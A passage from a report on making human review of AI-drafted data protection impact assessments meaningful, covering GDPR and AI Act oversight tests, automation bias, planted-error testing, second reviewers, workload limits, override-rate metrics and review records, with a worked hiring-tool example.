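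"Unable" is too strong given the law students and the dictated notes, but Green's argument still applies to any organisation that relies on reviewers without testing them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also holds, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should be fixed before it goes into use. If the council's drafting software invented a reference in every document, the council should repair or replace the software instead of asking reviewers to be more careful.

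Green's critique mainly concerns catching errors. Even if software takes over more of that work, a person still has to answer for the decision.

### Tests of meaningful involvement under Articles 22 and 14

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee routinely approve the results. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) likewise treats a decision as solely automated if no person has intervened meaningfully.

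Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard that output or stop the system. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the two laws still fall short on the quality of oversight. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives more detail, including on working conditions, training and the time reviewers need.

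Together, these sources suggest five tests, which an organisation can adapt to the review of assessments.

| Test | What to ask about the reviewer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can they recognise an error in the part they review? | An IT specialist checks the legal basis |
| Authority | Can they disagree with the project team without harm to their career? | They report to the manager who wants the tool |
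| Time | Can they read the draft and open its sources before the deadline? | The draft arrives an hour before the meeting |
| Information | Can they see the evidence and question people who know the system? | They receive only the finished text |
| Power to change the result | Does the project wait for them, and do their corrections take effect? | The council has already signed the contract |

These tests apply to assessments only by analogy, because a DPIA leads to a decision about a system, not about an individual. The AI Act also doesn't list software that drafts DPIAs as a high-risk use.

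The analogy between recruiters and DPIA reviewers is useful because both see a finished output and have reasons to accept it. But a recruiter makes many similar decisions, so a few months of records can reveal a habit of following the ranking, while a DPIA reviewer handles few documents, each with dozens of statements. The EDPS also focuses on people who supervise systems in operation and may have only seconds to react, whereas an assessment can wait.

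Even a reviewer who passes all five tests may not want to find problems, so the EDPS includes "fitting intentions" among its conditions for effective oversight. It cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received AI recommendations on hiring or lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. Someone outside human resources should therefore check the hiring tool's risk ratings.

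### Judging first and checking sources

A simple way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. The council can do this by hiding the software's risk ratings until the reviewer has read the description and evidence and entered their own. If the two ratings differ, the reviewer has to explain the final choice, and the software keeps both ratings.

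This method takes time and can backfire. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The council should therefore reserve the method for ratings and other judgements. Reviewers can check a fact such as a storage location more quickly and safely by opening the contract.

The software's explanations are a poor substitute for sources. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. According to the research in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out alone.

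The assistant in the debt collection study first extracted quotations, then located them in the case file, and only then wrote its recommendation. Students could open the original page. Their accuracy improved most on questions that required them to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment.

Checking a draft's sources does not reveal what the draft has left out. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions "even in principle", because the reviewer would have to redo the work. This goes a little too far, since a checklist can reveal that a required subject is missing. But Williams is right about omissions that no checklist covers. To find those, the reviewer needs the independent list of possible harms that the recruitment manager wrote before reading the draft.

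The form should also make it as easy to correct a statement as to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Many approval forms add such effort by asking for reasons only when the reviewer disagrees. The council's form should require a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or corrects a statement, at least for statements that lower a risk rating.

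### Planted errors

An organisation can measure d directly by inserting known errors into drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where screeners see fictional threats in X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and learn immediately whether they caught them.

A coordinator can test a reviewer by changing a few statements in a copy of a completed DPIA and putting the copy in the reviewer's queue. Reviewers should know that the council does this, but not which documents are tests. The altered copy must never reach the official who approves projects.

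Some of the planted errors should be omissions. A reviewer who catches nine of ten altered facts but only three of ten deletions has a d of 0.6 (12 out of 20), which hides a serious weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar weakness in AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

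Twenty planted errors also give only a rough estimate. With 12 found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The council would need about 90 planted errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points, so it may have to combine results from several reviewers or years.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Bastani and Cachon's finding that the more reliable an AI system is, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep checking it properly. Experiencing failures first-hand may also convince reviewers more than a warning in a training course. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The survey cannot show which came first, since students who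 check more will also find more invented citations.

Reviewers should know the software's measured error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested the effect of false reassurance on a language model that checked nine figures in short business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may react less strongly, but the council should still repeat a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy to reviewers only if the council's own tests support it.

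### Second reviewers and caseload limits

Severe cases justify a second reviewer. If two people each catch 60% of errors, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. If 30% of errors are of a kind that neither recognises, each has to catch 86% of the rest to reach 60% overall, and together they catch only 69%. The council should therefore choose two people with different knowledge, such as a lawyer and a recruiter.

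When two people review an assessment, they should work separately. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person confirm the first one's decision and having two people judge without knowing each other's view. Working separately reduces the first reviewer's influence on the second. Otherwise, the first may rely on the second to catch mistakes, while the second trusts the first one's signature. The AI Act requires separate verification by two people for certain uses of remote biometric identification. The council could require the same for every risk with the highest severity.

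No review design works if reviewers have too little time. At the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking a case of about 55 pages against over a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

Targets can have the same effect. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts from 2016 to 2019. Employees were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume.

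The EDPS checklist covers whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and can work on reviews without other tasks, but it sets no number. The council can base the limit on how long a review takes. If one like the email tool's takes five hours, the limit is one a day. For short assessments, the council can compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in the day, and set the limit below the point where they start to miss more.

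### Override rate, time per case and errors caught

Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* recommends checking how often recruiters depart from a tool's recommendation, how long they take and whether they can see the underlying data. The same checks can help show whether people are approving assessments without properly reviewing them, but each can mislead on its own.

| Figure | Possible sign of empty review | Innocent explanation | How someone could improve the figure without better review |
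|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The reviewer almost never makes a material change | The drafts are good | Making unnecessary changes |
| Time per case | The review is shorter than reading the document would take | Only one page has changed since the last review | Leaving the document open during lunch |
| Planted errors caught | The reviewer misses most of them | The errors were unusually subtle | Learning to recognise test documents |

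The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the software's result. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The right override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, so this figure alone does not show that the officers reviewed carelessly. If 4% of the council's short assessments contain a material error and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, the reviewer should change about 2.4% of all short assessments. Even a diligent reviewer would then have a 38% chance of changing nothing in 40 cases.

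Full DPIAs are different because nearly every draft needs material changes. If 90% of drafts contain one material error and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, the chance that the reviewer changes nothing in five drafts is about 2%. A reviewer who approves five drafts unchanged probably isn't reading them closely.

A normal override rate does not prove that the changes were right. Suppose ten out of 100 assessments are wrong, and two reviewers each change ten. One corrects eight of the wrong ones, while the other picks ten at random and corrects only one. Both have an override rate of 10%. The council should therefore have someone check a sample of the assessments each reviewer changed and a sample of those they left alone.

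Review time is useful mainly for detecting reviews that cannot have been thorough. A 12,000-word DPIA takes 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so nobody can have read all of it within six minutes of first opening it. A longer time is only weak evidence of a thorough review. Rewarding speed would also be a mistake. Lijo imagines two analysts who check the same AI-drafted brief. One fixes two wrong figures in 34 minutes, while the other approves the brief in six and looks more productive if only time is measured.

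*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a single case rarely shows whether someone has relied too much on software, because establishing a psychological bias usually requires many observations. The council should look at all three figures over several months and then talk to the reviewer. An impossible workload or a form that hides the sources may be causing the over-reliance, and disciplining the reviewer would not fix either problem.

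### The review record

A review record should show someone who was not there what the reviewer checked and how the review affected the result. This is especially important when the reviewer found nothing wrong, because an unchanged document looks the same whether or not anyone read it.

The software can record which version of the document the reviewer opened, when, and which passages, but the reviewer has to write the findings and reasons personally. The council should log no more than it needs. Recording everything reviewers do on their computers would amount to systematic monitoring of employees, who can count as vulnerable people under the Article 29 Working Party's criteria, and the log would then probably need its own DPIA.

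In the council's case, the vendor delivers its bias test for version 4 of the hiring tool at the end of April 2027. The software updates the DPIA and reports that the tool ranks 4% of suitable applicants with career breaks too low, which is below the chief executive's limit of 5%. It proposes lowering the likelihood of this harm from 4 to 2. The council's internal auditor, who has no role in the project, reviews the update.

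| Entry | A record that proves little | The auditor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | "Compliance team" | The auditor's name and position, and a statement that they have no role in the project |
| Document | "Hiring tool DPIA" | Version 7, with all changes since version 6 |
| Question | "General review" | Does the test cover version 4, and is every group within the 5% limit? |
| First judgement | None | Likelihood 4, entered after reading the test report and before seeing the software's proposal |
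| Sources | "All relevant documents" | The vendor's test report, including the annex on career breaks |
| Finding | "No comments" | The 4% average hides a much higher rate for long breaks |
| Result | "Approved" | Likelihood stays at 4, and the condition for launch is not met |
| Not checked | Blank | The security section, which the IT specialist reviews |

The vendor tested 400 suitable applicants with career breaks. Of the 300 whose breaks lasted up to two years, the tool ranked six too low, or 2%. Of the 100 with longer breaks, it ranked ten too low, or 10%. The total is 16 out of 400, which is the 4% in the draft. The software quoted the vendor's summary correctly, and a reviewer who checked only that quotation would have approved the update. But the chief executive's limit applies to every group the vendor tests, so the tool stays off.
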